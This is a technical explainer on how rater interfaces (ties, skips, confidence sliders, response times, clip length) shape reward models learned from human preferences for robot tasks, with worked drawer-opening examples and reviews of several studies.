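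Many of the 242 were probably shared failures, since no system completed more than 13% of its tasks in any category. The main ranking in *RoboColosseum* distinguishes shared failures from shared successes. Because the tasks vary widely in difficulty, Nguyen and colleagues use a record of which policies succeeded to estimate both each task's difficulty and each policy's ability. Two successes are evidence that a task is easy, and two failures are evidence that it is hard. Equal labels don't give a reward model this information. Two failed attempts at a drawer task and two successful ones get the same label of 0.5, so the model can learn which pair deserves the higher return only from comparisons between a failure and a success.

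### How wording changes the answer

How often raters call a tie depends partly on how the interface defines one. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to judge pairs of videos of robots attempting the same task. The judge may call a tie only when both videos "genuinely show the same level of task completion" and it can find no meaningful difference. This strict wording was chosen to avoid producing too many uninformative ties. The judge must also compare the final states first, and consider efficiency, smoothness and side effects only if those states are similar. This order settles many trade-offs before the judge considers a tie.

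The threshold model illustrates how much wording could matter. Suppose raters have a $\delta$ of 0.5 under a strict definition and 2 under a loose one, such as "about the same". For a pair whose true gap is 2, they would call a tie 11% of the time under the strict definition and 48% under the loose one. If the designer stores those ties as 0.5, the best-fitting reward model has a gap of 1.9 for the strict answers and 1.05 for the loose ones.

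Loose wording shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones. With $\delta = 2$, a true gap of 5 comes out as 3.7 and a true gap of 0.5 as 0.21. Several slight improvements then count for less than they should against one large one. Shrinking every gap by the same factor would do little harm, because the robot would still prefer the same behaviour. Mixing raters who interpret the words differently adds another distortion, since the gap learned for a pair depends on who judged it.

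A strict definition also has a drawback. A rater may see an obvious difference between a slammed drawer and a half-open one but be unable to say which is better. Under Wang and colleagues' wording, that rater can't honestly choose "equally good", and has to guess again if the only other buttons are "left" and "right".

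## What is kept and what is lost when a rater skips a pair?

Many interfaces let raters skip a pair because "left", "right" and "equally good" don't cover the case where a rater sees a clear difference between two clips but can't rank them. In *Human-guided Robot Behavior Learning*, Zhan, Tao and Cao (2020) used five-second clips of simulated robots. Like Christiano and colleagues, they left "incomparable" pairs out of the database.

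A skipped pair adds nothing to the loss, so it can't train the reward model on a wrong label. Suppose a rater judges 70 of 100 pairs correctly and has no idea about the other 30. If forced to choose, the rater will guess on those 30 and get about 15 wrong. With a skip button, only the 70 correct labels enter the dataset. If the 30 skipped pairs were a random sample, the only harm would be a smaller dataset, which would increase sampling error by about 20%.

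Raters do not skip at random. In *CLARIFY*, Mu and colleagues answered a smaller share of pairs as the difference in true return shrank. People may also skip because the robot's arm blocks the view, or because each clip is better in a different way. These reasons all depend on what the robot is doing, so skipping can remove a whole kind of behaviour from the data.

### A gap next to the handle

Suppose a robot arm is learning to reach for a drawer handle, and each clip ends with the gripper at some distance from it. At 4 cm or more, the rater can see the handle clearly. Below 4 cm, the gripper hides it, and the rater skips every pair that includes such a clip. The true return rises by 1 point for each centimetre the gripper moves closer, until it is 1 cm away, where the fingers should close. At 0 cm, the gripper has jammed against the drawer.

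| Final distance | True return | Any labels? | Model that continues the trend | Model that levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | 2 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 6 cm | 4 | yes | 4 | 4 |
| 4 cm | 6 | yes | 6 | 6 |
| 2 cm | 8 | no | 8 | 6 |
| 1 cm | 9 | no | 9 | 6 |
| 0 cm | 3 | no | 10 | 6 |

The two reward models have the same loss because their predictions match wherever there are labels. The network and its starting weights determine which one training produces, and the rater has no influence on it. A policy trained on the model that continues the trend will push the gripper into the drawer. Under the model that levels off, every position within 4 cm is equally good, so lining up a grasp earns the robot no extra reward.

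More queries of the same kind don't solve this. As the robot improves, it spends more time near the handle, so more of its clips are impossible to judge and the skip rate rises. A single answer comparing a close-up with a clip that isn't one would help much more. If the rater could see that the jammed clip was worse than the one that stops at 4 cm, the answer would produce a gradient of magnitude 0.98 for the model that continues the trend, because that model scores the jammed clip 4 points higher. Losing only the pairs in which both clips are close-ups is therefore much less harmful than losing every pair that contains one.

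Similarly, in the drawer experiment in *Goodhart in the Planner*, losing random pairs did no harm, but losing the undecided ones ruined the result.

In Zhan and colleagues' system, such a gap can also become invisible. To save human time, a second network learns from the human answers and then takes over the labelling. People can mark a pair as incomparable, but the network can't, so it labels every pair it receives, including the kinds that people skipped. The database then contains labels for those pairs, but the network extrapolated them from answers about other kinds of pairs.

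### The answers that remain

Skipping can also distort the answers that raters do give. A rater's impression of a pair varies from one viewing to the next. If raters answer only when the impression is strong, their answers are more one-sided than their underlying preference.

The threshold model from the previous section can show the size of this effect. Suppose that raters press "skip" in the cases where they would otherwise have pressed "about equal". A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the remaining answers then learns a gap of

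$$\hat\Delta = \ln\frac{P_1}{P_2} = \ln\frac{1+e^{\delta+\Delta}}{1+e^{\delta-\Delta}}$$

The table compares this with storing the same undecided answers as ties, for raters with a threshold of $\delta = 2$.

| True gap | Learned gap if undecided answers count as 0.5 | Learned gap if undecided answers are left out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 7.0 |

Leaving out undecided answers widens the estimated gaps between segments, while counting them as 0.5 shrinks the gaps. The better segment still comes out ahead in both cases, but the relative value of small and large improvements changes. In true returns, ten improvements of 0.5 are worth one improvement of 5. When undecided answers are left out, eight are enough, and when they count as 0.5, it takes about 17.

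Davidson's model, which keeps the odds between the two segments fixed, predicts no such distortion from skips. The size of the distortion therefore depends on which model describes raters better. Neither model covers a rater who skips because the handle is out of sight, since that skip doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

### Two rules with the same name

Researchers have given the same name to different rules for when a scripted teacher skips a pair. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) have the teacher skip a pair if both segments earn too little reward. They reason that a person who sees nothing desirable in either clip would want to discard the query. The scripted teacher in *CLARIFY* instead skips a pair when the two returns are close.

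The table shows how the rules treat three pairs if both use a threshold of 2.

| Returns of the two segments | Low-return rule (*B-Pref*) | Close-return rule (*CLARIFY*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.5 | skip | skip |
| 20 and 21 | answer | skip |
| 1 and 30 | answer | answer |

When rewards are never negative and both rules use the same threshold, any pair that the low-return rule skips is also a close pair, because both returns lie between zero and the threshold. The rules differ only on pairs of better attempts with similar returns. Those pairs matter most late in training, when the robot can already open the drawer and has to learn to do it well.

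Results under the low-return rule don't apply to the close-return rule, because a robot that learns well without comparisons between two failures may still need comparisons between two similar successes.

People follow neither rule exactly, since a hidden handle could make them skip even the pair with returns of 1 and 30.

### How the *B-Pref* teachers answer

The program in *B-Pref* works through each query in a fixed order. It adds up the true reward over each segment, and if even the higher return is below the skip threshold, it discards the pair. Otherwise, if the returns differ by less than the equal threshold, it answers "equally good". For the remaining pairs, it draws a preference from the Bradley-Terry formula, using the true difference in return $\Delta^*$ and a rationality constant $\beta$:

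$$P(\text{segment 1}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta^*}}$$

The program always chooses the better segment when $\beta$ is very large, and chooses either segment with equal probability when $\beta = 0$. When choosing, it can also give less weight to early steps, to imitate a rater who mainly remembers how a clip ended. It then reverses the preference with probability $\epsilon$.

Lee and colleagues built six teachers from this program. One answers perfectly, and each of the others has a single imperfection.

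| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | always picks the segment with the higher true return |
| Stoc | draws its answers with $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistake | reverses 10% of its preferences at random |
| Skip | discards a pair if both returns are low |
| Equal | calls a pair equal if the returns are close |
| Myopic | gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next |

The Stoc teacher picks the better segment 99% of the time when the returns differ by 5 and 62% of the time when they differ by 0.5. Its errors therefore occur mostly on close pairs, whereas the Mistake teacher is equally likely to err on any pair.

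The thresholds for Skip and Equal are both 10% of the current policy's average reward over the length of a segment. If the policy averages 400 over a 1,000-step episode, a 50-step segment averages 20 and the threshold is 2. Early in training, the robot gets almost no reward, so the threshold is close to zero. The Skip teacher therefore still compares poor early attempts, and its threshold rises as the robot improves.

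### When skipping did better than perfect answers

Lee and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk on two legs, walk on four legs, press a button and sweep an object into a hole. They ran PEBBLE and PrefPPO, an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, ten times in each condition. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers and often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On four-legged walking, robots trained with the Equal and Skip teachers did better than those trained with the Oracle.

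The paper plots these results without printing the values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. Its discussion describes the Skip teacher as skipping pairs with similar behaviour, but the published algorithm checks only whether both returns are low. The results therefore support discarding pairs of failures, but not skipping close pairs in general.

Perfect answers surprisingly came second, and Lee and colleagues did not test why. The Oracle's labels may be correct but exaggerated. It gives the same firm label to returns of 0.5 and 0.6 as to returns of 0.5 and 30, and a firm label keeps pushing the predicted returns apart. If a four-legged robot has fallen over in both clips, the tiny difference in reward may reflect how it is lying. The Skip teacher removes such pairs and the Equal teacher labels them as ties, so neither trains the reward model to reproduce the difference. This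 would explain why both teachers did better, but it is a guess.

Skip may also help by removing pairs in which both robots fail, so that pairs with at least one walking robot make up more of the loss. This could help even though Skip provides fewer labels, since a skipped query still takes up a place in the batch in the published pseudocode. Chance could also explain part of the advantage, because an imperfect teacher may sometimes beat the Oracle when several teachers are compared across four tasks and two training methods.

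The experiment doesn't test the choice that a human rater faces. The Skip teacher would have labeled every skipped pair correctly, so each skip loses a correct label, whereas a person who doesn't skip a difficult pair may have to guess. To compare skipping with guessing, Lee and colleagues would have needed one teacher that makes Stoc's errors on close pairs and another that skips those same pairs, but they changed only one setting at a time. The poor results with Stoc suggest that skipping could help, provided the missing pairs don't leave a gap like the one next to the handle.

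### Skips in recent simulations

Kim and Choi (2026) still use these rules in *To Go Far, Go Together*, where they trained robots for simulated users who each prefer a particular speed and, in some tasks, a particular height or energy use. In their noisy condition, every user has all five *B-Pref* imperfections. The program discards a pair if the better segment earns less than 10% of that user's average across a fixed pool of segments. Because the imperfections act together, the results don't show what skipping contributes.

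This version of the rule could remove far more answers from users with unusual tastes. Suppose only 5% of the segments are near the speed that a user wants and the rest earn almost nothing. In about 90% of random pairs ($0.95^2$), neither segment is near that speed, and the rule discards all of these pairs. If half the segments suit the user, it discards only 25%. For someone who wants the robot to run at 5 metres per second, the rule might discard a comparison between 1 and 2 metres per second. That person could easily say that 2 is closer, and a slow robot could learn from that answer to run faster.

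*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* cites *B-Pref* but replaces its skip rule with random deletion. Its simulated users rate single clips as good or bad, and the skip noise removes a label with a probability of 10% or 25%, depending on the noise level. Since each label receives only one of five types of noise, about 2% or 5% of all labels go missing, which is one to three labels for a user who rates 50 clips. This tests whether a method can cope with slightly less data, but not what happens when every label for one kind of behaviour is missing.

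### Human raters with a skip button

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) added a skip button because the clips people had to compare often looked identical, differing only slightly in the positions of the robot's joints. This problem had not appeared with scripted teachers. The system chose these queries because several reward models disagreed on them. It trained a reward model on earlier tasks so that it could learn a new task from few answers. With so few answers, each error also mattered more.

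Hejna and Sadigh also chose more of the queries at random, so that hard pairs would come up less often, and let the policy train for longer between feedback sessions. They did not test the changes separately, so the study doesn't show how much the skip button helped.

In the main human experiment, one expert who knew the benchmarks gave feedback on four simulated tasks: moving a point to a target, reaching with a two-jointed arm, closing a window and closing a door. For each task, the expert trained two policies with Hejna and Sadigh's method and two with PEBBLE. Skipped queries counted towards the feedback budget. Hejna and Sadigh write that skips were not very frequent, but they show the rates only in a bar chart.

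On the window and door tasks, the expert skipped fewer queries and answered more accurately with Hejna and Sadigh's method than with PEBBLE. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that the earlier training led the robot to interact with objects sooner, which made its behaviours easier to tell apart. On the reaching task, they found no clear difference in how hard the queries were. A skip rate therefore depends on the robot's behaviour as well as on the rater, and can fall when a better starting policy produces clearer clips.

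Some skip rates are much higher. In *CLARIFY*, raters skipped 47% of the walker pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement. Forcing them to choose would have produced a label for every pair, but many would have been guesses. A rater who is always right on clear pairs and guesses on the rest is 75% accurate when half of the pairs are unclear. In a further test by Hejna and Sadigh, four people each trained reaching policies with 48 answers per policy, and performance declined once accuracy dropped below about 75%. Four people are too few to establish a general limit, but the result suggests that losing nearly half of the labels could be better than having raters guess.

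A skip is more useful if the system keeps the pair and records that the rater skipped it. A designer can then plot the skip rate against something measurable, such as the gripper's distance from the handle. If nearly all the skips fall within 4 cm of the handle, the reward model is extrapolating in that region, however accurate it is on the answered pairs. Mu and colleagues use the skipped pairs themselves as training data.

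The plot would show where raters struggle but not why. Zhan and colleagues' "incomparable" option and Hejna and Sadigh's "skip" option each cover every reason for not answering. A follow-up question could separate "I can't see the handle", which calls for another camera angle, from "they look the same", which may need no further action. It would add only a second or two per skipped pair.

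## Can confidence ratings separate weak preferences from guesses?

Tie and skip buttons let an unsure rater avoid picking a clip, but they record nothing about how firmly other raters mean their picks. With a rating scale, the rater picks a clip and also indicates how firmly they mean it, using a format such as a slider, a choice between "slightly better" and "much better", or the question "How sure are you?" These formats don't all measure the same thing, since a strength rating describes how much better one clip is, while a confidence rating describes how likely the rater thinks the answer is to be right.

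Suppose a rater compares two close-up clips of a drawer, and the drawer opens a centimetre further in one of them. The extra centimetre adds only 0.5 points of return, but the rater is 95% sure which clip shows it. In another pair, the robot's elbow hides the handle, and the rater is only 70% sure that the gripper caught the handle in the first clip and missed it in the second. The first clip's return is 5 points higher than the second's if the rater is right, and 5 points lower if it was the other way round.

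If many raters answer with these odds, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices learns a gap of $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$ for the close-ups and $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ for the hidden handle. The close-ups should have the smaller gap, because their true gap is 0.5, while the expected gap for the hidden handle is $0.7 \times 5 - 0.3 \times 5 = 2$. A rating can correct this only if the designer knows whether the rater was reporting how strong the preference was or how sure they were of it.

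People have some sense of when they are guessing. In the human test in *DAPPER*, participants called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable and were right on more than 80% of the rest. If they had guessed on the indistinguishable pairs and been right on exactly 80% of the rest, their overall accuracy would have been 62%. The "indistinguishable" button works here as a very coarse confidence rating. A skip option is an imperfect guide, though, since raters in *CLARIFY* had one and still made more mistakes on close pairs.

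### From a rating to a loss

Suppose the rater picks the first clip in the pair with the hidden handle and gives a confidence rating of $r = 0.4$, on a scale where 0 is a pure guess and 1 is certainty. This rating corresponds to being right 70% of the time, which is 40% of the way from guessing (50%) to certainty (100%). A designer can use the rating in training in at least three ways.

A soft target replaces the firm label with a probability, here $\mu = 0.5 + r/2 = 0.7$. The usual cross-entropy loss is then lowest at a gap of 0.85.

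Using the rating $r$ as a weight keeps the firm label and multiplies the loss by $r$, so $L = -r \log \hat P$. The answer still favours the first clip but contributes less to the loss.

A margin asks the reward model for a minimum lead $m$:

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{\,m-\Delta}}$$

If the largest gap in the task is 5, the designer might set $m = 5r = 2$. The table gives the gradient on $\Delta$ for each method. A negative gradient widens the gap in favour of the first clip.

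| Use of the rating | Gap of 0 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (firm label) | −0.50 | −0.12 | −0.007 |
| Soft target of 0.7 | −0.20 | +0.18 | +0.29 |
| Weight of 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.003 |
| Margin of 2 | −0.88 | −0.50 | −0.05 |

The soft target and the weight initially push the gap up equally hard. Once the gap passes 0.85, the soft target reduces it, while the weight keeps increasing it slowly. A weight matters mostly when answers conflict. If two raters disagree about a pair and their answers are weighted 0.8 and 0.2, the best-fitting gap is $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ in favour of the more confident rater's choice. The margin pushes the gap up hardest and continues past 2, where a hinge loss, $\max(0, m - \Delta)$, would stop.

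A confidence rating is better used as a weight than as a margin, because a margin specifies the size of the difference, which only a strength rating measures. If the rater's 95% confidence in the close-ups, a rating of 0.9, were used as a margin, it would require a gap of 4.5 for a difference worth 0.5. A strength rating for the same pair would be 0.1, and using that as a weight would nearly discard an answer that is almost certainly right. A soft target treats strength and confidence as the same quantity, as the Bradley-Terry model does.

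The three methods also handle guesses differently. As the confidence rating falls to zero, the soft target becomes an equal label, which distorts trade-offs and unclear clips. The weight becomes a skip, which leaves gaps where raters are unsure. The margin becomes an ordinary forced choice, which turns guesses about near-identical pairs into firm preferences.

### A slider for robot trajectories

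Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, put a slider between two robot videos. The middle means no preference and each end means a strong one, so the slider asks about strength. In their model, $D$ is the largest difference in reward between any two available trajectories, and each user has a saturation parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. An error-free user pushes the slider all the way once the gap reaches $\alpha D$. For smaller gaps, the position is

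$$\psi = \frac{\Delta}{\alpha D}$$

If $D$ is 10 and the gap is 2, a user with $\alpha = 1$ moves the slider to 0.2 and a user with $\alpha = 0.4$ moves it to 0.5. The program estimates $\alpha$ along with the reward function. Given that estimate, an answer partway along the slider determines the size of the gap, and an answer at the end sets a minimum size, much like a margin. A plain choice shows only which segment is better.

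Real users don't position the slider exactly, so Wilde and colleagues add random noise to its position, with the same spread everywhere on the scale. Their model therefore can't represent a rater who is sure about a small difference or unsure about a large one. It treats someone who stays near the middle because an elbow blocks the view the same as someone who clearly saw a small difference.

In a driving simulation with 284 simulated users, the slider brought the learned reward weights closer to the true ones, by roughly 0.1 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. The simulated users followed the slider formula, so the test favoured the slider. Wilde and colleagues then ran two online studies, with 18 and 14 people, comparing the slider with a three-button interface that included an "About Equal" option. In these studies a Fetch robot served a drink, and participants could care about the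 choice of drink, the robot's speed, the height of its path, which way a pan was turned and whether the drink passed over the pan. They answered ten queries with each method, then used the slider on ten new pairs to test the program's predictions.

| | Slider | Three buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of new answers, random queries (18 people) | −36.2 | −51.2 |
| Log-likelihood of new answers, informative queries (14 people) | −28.8 | −46.0 |
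| Satisfaction with the robot's final behaviour, random queries (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Satisfaction with the robot's final behaviour, informative queries (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Ease of use, first and second study (1–5) | 3.8, 3.6 | 4.5, 4.6 |

The slider led to clearly better predictions than the buttons in both studies, as measured by log-likelihood, where values closer to zero are better. But people were not significantly happier with the robot it produced. They found the buttons easier and didn't find the slider more expressive. Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten queries of any kind may have been enough for such a simple task, since average satisfaction was around 4 throughout.

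The prediction scores also call for caution. Assuming they use natural logarithms, a program that treated all 21 slider positions as equally likely would score about −30 on ten answers, and the best slider result is barely better. Part of the slider's advantage may come from learning how each person uses a slider, which button presses reveal only indirectly. Wilde and colleagues checked for this with a test set of half button answers and half slider answers. The slider still did better, but the slider answers in the set may have favored it.

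In a pilot with three people, the noise level was 0.35 on a slider that runs from −1 to 1. At that level, a rater who means 0.35 will put the slider on the wrong side of zero about one time in six. Wilde and colleagues take the high figure as a sign that their noise model may be wrong. Noise this high also makes a single mild rating weak evidence even of which clip the rater prefers.

### Asking which pair is easier

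*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gathers information about preference strength without asking raters for a number. Its distinguishability query shows the rater two pairs of trajectories. The rater says which pair is easier to distinguish, then states a preference for that pair only.

If strong preferences are easier to judge, the answer reveals that the gap in the easier pair is larger than the gap in the other. In symbols, choosing pair A over pair B means

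$$|\Delta_A| > |\Delta_B|$$

and the preference then gives the sign of $\Delta_A$. Suppose the reward model predicts a gap of 1 for A and 3 for B. Even if it has the right winner in both pairs, this answer shows that at least one of the gaps is the wrong size. A single firm preference on either pair would agree with the model and correct nothing.

Feng and colleagues tested the query on robots learning to move and to manipulate objects. They report that the robots learned faster than with earlier methods and that people found the questions easier. But the rater must consider four clips to give one preference, so the effort saved depends on how hard the avoided pair would have been to compare.

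Inferring strength of preference from ease fails for the two drawer pairs. A rater would find the close-ups easier than the clips with the hidden handle, so the program would estimate a larger difference for the 0.5-point pair than for the 5-point pair. Equal-value pairs could also cause errors. A gripper approaching from the left is very easy to distinguish from one approaching from above, even if the rater has no preference between them. Asking which pair is easier to compare, as Feng and colleagues described the question in a 2024 workshop version, could help because it seems less likely to make raters think only about visual difference. With either wording, difficulty caused by a hidden handle would still look like a weak preference.

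### Response time

A program can also time the rater, which requires no extra question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a barrier at $+a$ or $-a$, and then chooses the corresponding option. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate $u$, the strength of the preference. The chance of choosing the better option and the average decision time are

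$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2au}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{a}{u}\tanh(au)$$

The choice formula is the Bradley-Terry model with $\Delta = 2au$. With the barrier at 1, the formulas give these values (the time unit is arbitrary):

| Strength $u$ | Chooses the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | over 99.99% | 0.17 |

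Response times are a poor way to separate weak preferences from guesses. Between a pure guess and a preference strength of 0.5, the average decision time falls by only 8%, and individual times vary far more than that. Choices distinguish these two cases better. Response times are more useful for strong preferences. People pick the better option nearly every time at strengths of both 3 and 6, so their choices hardly distinguish the two, but they decide in half the time at 6. Li, Zhang and colleagues also conclude from their theory and simulations that response times help most with strong preferences and add little with weak ones, though they do no harm there.

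To test the method on realistic users, Li, Zhang and colleagues fitted the diffusion model to participants in three existing datasets, then simulated new answers from the fitted models. Using response times made the program more likely to find each simulated person's favourite option. But all the simulated answers obeyed the diffusion model, which assumes that each person spends a constant amount of time taking in the question. Robot videos are likely to break that assumption, because a rater watching a gripper approach a handle can't decide until it gets there, however strong the eventual preference. Li, Zhang and colleagues also raise the problem of inattentive raters in crowdsourced work. A rater who sees the elbow in the way, gives up and clicks at random after a second would seem to have a very strong preference.

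### Raters who use the scale differently

Some people rarely move a slider past the halfway point, and others push it to the end for any visible difference. Two raters with the same underlying preference can therefore give ratings of 0.3 and 0.8, which the soft-target formula turns into gaps of 0.62 and 2.2. Response times have the same problem, because a careful person has a higher barrier $a$ in the diffusion model and so answers more slowly even when the preference is just as strong.

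One option is to calibrate each rater separately, as Wilde and colleagues do by estimating $\alpha$ for each user. A simpler method is to divide a rater's scores by that rater's average, but this assumes that all raters saw similar pairs. If one rater saw mostly obvious pairs, their high ratings would be correct, and dividing by the average would wrongly shrink them.

A more cautious reply is to keep only the order of each rater's ratings. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, group comparisons by rater and rank them from strongest to weakest within each group. Kaufmann and one of his co-authors, Eyke Hüllermeier, also worked on *Comparing Comparisons*, and the methods share the idea of comparing one preference with another. Suppose a rater has answered two queries. Let $s_1$ be the predicted gap in favour of the chosen clip for the stronger preference, and $s_2$ the same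 for the weaker one. The loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1} - \log\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always ranks last. If both gaps are 0, the gradients are −0.67 on the stronger preference and −0.17 on the weaker one, so training widens the stronger gap four times as fast. If both gaps are 3, the gradients are −0.51 and +0.44, so training narrows the weaker one. When a rater has given only one answer, the method reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss. A guess that ranks last still counts as a preference, but at a gap of zero its gradient is only a third as large as that of an ordinary firm label.

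Kaufmann and colleagues first tested this method on simulated response times from raters who worked at different speeds. It needed 61–83% of the data to match a Bradley-Terry model trained on all of it. When the program ranked all the raters' times together, the method lost most of its advantage.

Real ratings helped much less. The human data in *ResponseRank* come from 227 crowdworkers who compared pieces of text, with four people judging each pair. Ranking pairs by how far the four people agreed raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. Ranking them by whether the rater had called the preference "slight" or "clear" raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response times were no use, as faster answers had only very slightly higher agreement (a correlation of −0.08 within each rater). Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that also asking the crowdworkers for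 ratings and reasons obscured any link.

Using the same agreement signal as a soft target in the ordinary loss improved the benchmark result by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. So how the signal was used in training made a considerable difference.

Using rater agreement to measure preference strength takes a lot of labeling, because every pair of trajectories needs several raters. It can also be misleading when the handle is hidden, because four raters who can't see it will often split. The program will then record a weak preference, even though one trajectory may have succeeded and the other failed.

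For robots, the evidence on ranking by strength comes from simulation. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on 4,000 pairs of segments in each of four control tasks, using the exact difference in return as the strength of each preference. Even with these perfect ratings, the results were mixed. The average return rose from 21 to 168 on a swimming task but fell from 2,532 to 2,364 on a walking task. There were only five runs of each, and the swimming results had a standard deviation of 145.

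Neither calibration nor ranking helps if one rater uses the scale for strength and another uses it for confidence, or if the same rater switches between them. An interface could avoid this by asking "How much better?" and "How sure are you?" separately, then using the first answer as a margin and the second as a weight. The close-ups would get a margin of 0.5 and a weight of 0.9. The hidden handle would get a margin of 5, because the rater believes the difference is large, and a weight of 0.4. At a predicted gap of zero, the gradients would be −0.56 for the close-ups and −0.40 for the hidden handle, so the uncertain answer would count for less without being recorded as a small difference. This relies on raters not confusing the two questions, and it adds two judgements to a task that takes them a few seconds.

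## How long should the clips be?

A one-second clip of a gripper approaching a drawer is quick to watch, and the rater's answer applies to only a few dozen steps. But the clip may stop before the fingers close, so the rater can't tell whether the attempt worked. A clip of the whole attempt shows how it ended, but it takes longer to watch and is more likely to contain both good and bad moments, which can turn an easy choice into a trade-off.

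Suppose two robots each open a drawer, with these true returns for each part of the job:

| Part of the run | Robot A | Robot B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Grasping | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Pulling | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Whole run | 6 | 6 | 0 |

A rater who watches both runs in full and answers "equally good" is right, but the reward model learns only that the differences between the runs add up to zero. Asking about each part separately would show that A reaches and pulls better and B grasps better, though this requires three questions instead of one.

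Longer clips produce more accurate labels when one robot is slightly better throughout. If its reward is 0.05 higher at every step, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people comparing single steps will be right 51% of the time. Over 50 steps, the gap adds up to 2.5 and the predicted accuracy rises to 92%.

### Why one to two seconds?

Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds in all their experiments. At three to five seconds per answer, 700 answers take between 35 minutes and an hour. They estimated that comparing whole trajectories, as some earlier researchers had done, would take a person about ten times as long per answer, or 6 to 10 hours for 700 answers.

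In early experiments, shortening clips below one to two seconds did not significantly reduce the time people needed for each clip, presumably because they spend much of that time deciding rather than watching.

The time a comparison takes also depends on how alike the clips are. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 people gave an average of 8.7 preferences a minute, compared with 14 ratings a minute when they judged single clips. For a simulated cheetah, a preference took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two videos were very similar. Shortening such similar clips would not help the rater much, and could cut out the small difference they are looking for.

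Christiano and colleagues also tested single frames on simulated robot tasks, with a scripted teacher giving the answers. Matching the results from clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. More generally, they found that longer clips were more useful per answer but less useful per frame. People would also have difficulty judging movement from a still image. That difficulty doesn't explain the poor single-frame results, because the scripted teacher knew the true reward.

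Clips of one to two seconds can still be too short. In the Atari game Qbert, the program did not learn to beat the first level from human answers, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that short Qbert clips may be confusing and hard to evaluate. The program eventually came close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning when a scripted teacher gave the answers. The clips therefore contained enough information for a judge who knew the score, which fits the suggestion that people found them hard to evaluate. But the human result comes from a single run, and there was no comparison run with longer clips.

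### Reward collected and regret

A clip that ends too early causes a further problem, because people may judge where the robot is heading while the reward model adds up only what happened on screen. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose replacing the return in the preference formula with regret. Let $V^*$ be the most reward that the robot could still collect from a given state. If chance plays no part in the robot's movements, the regret of a clip with return $R$ is

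$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left(R + V^*(\text{end})\right)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, except that $\Delta$ is now the second clip's regret minus the first's.

A clip in which the robot does everything right has a regret of zero, however little reward it collects before the cut.

Suppose a robot loses 2 points for each step it moves its gripper and 1 point for each step it waits. Opening the drawer earns 20 points and ends the task. Two robots each start five moves away from having the drawer open. One moves towards that goal at every step, and the other waits.

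| Clip | Return | $V^*$ at start | $V^*$ at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, 4 steps | −8 | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| Waiting, 4 steps | −4 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Moving, 5 steps | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting, 5 steps | −5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The four-step clips end just before the drawer opens. The waiting robot is ahead by 4 points on return, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 98% of people will prefer it. On regret, the moving robot is ahead by 4, and the formula predicts that 98% will prefer the moving robot instead. With one more step, the drawer opens and the moving robot is ahead on both measures.

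When chance plays no part in the outcome, the two measures always agree if both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Longer clips can therefore reduce the conflict, but length alone doesn't remove it because segments in preference learning usually start in different states. When chance does matter, Knox and colleagues measure regret by the quality of the decisions, not their results. A well-aimed grasp that slips through bad luck then has zero regret, but a longer clip would show a rater only that it failed.

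### Which measure do people use?

Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which moving a van around a grid costs money and reaching the destination earns it. They then asked participants to compare pairs of clips, mostly three moves long, and answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". After removing people who had misunderstood the game or seemed inattentive, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 of the 143 participants. They left out the "can't tell" answers.

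Regret predicted the answers better than return, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 against 0.62. Predicting 50% for every pair gives 0.69, so neither measure predicts individual answers well. A more flexible formula, which weighted the value of the start state, the return and the value of the end state separately, had a loss of 0.55. With the weight on return scaled to 1, the end state's value had a weight of 0.94 and the start state's value had a weight of −0.53. People gave the van's prospects at the end of the clip almost as much weight as the money it made during the clip, but only partly adjusted for where it started.

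If this holds for robot videos, every answer about a short clip depends partly on what the rater expects to happen next. Someone who knows the robot can see that a gripper one centimetre from the handle will probably succeed. A new rater may not realise that a gripper is approaching at an angle from which its fingers can't close. The delivery game offers little evidence about new raters, because the researchers had taught all the participants the rules and the value of each outcome.

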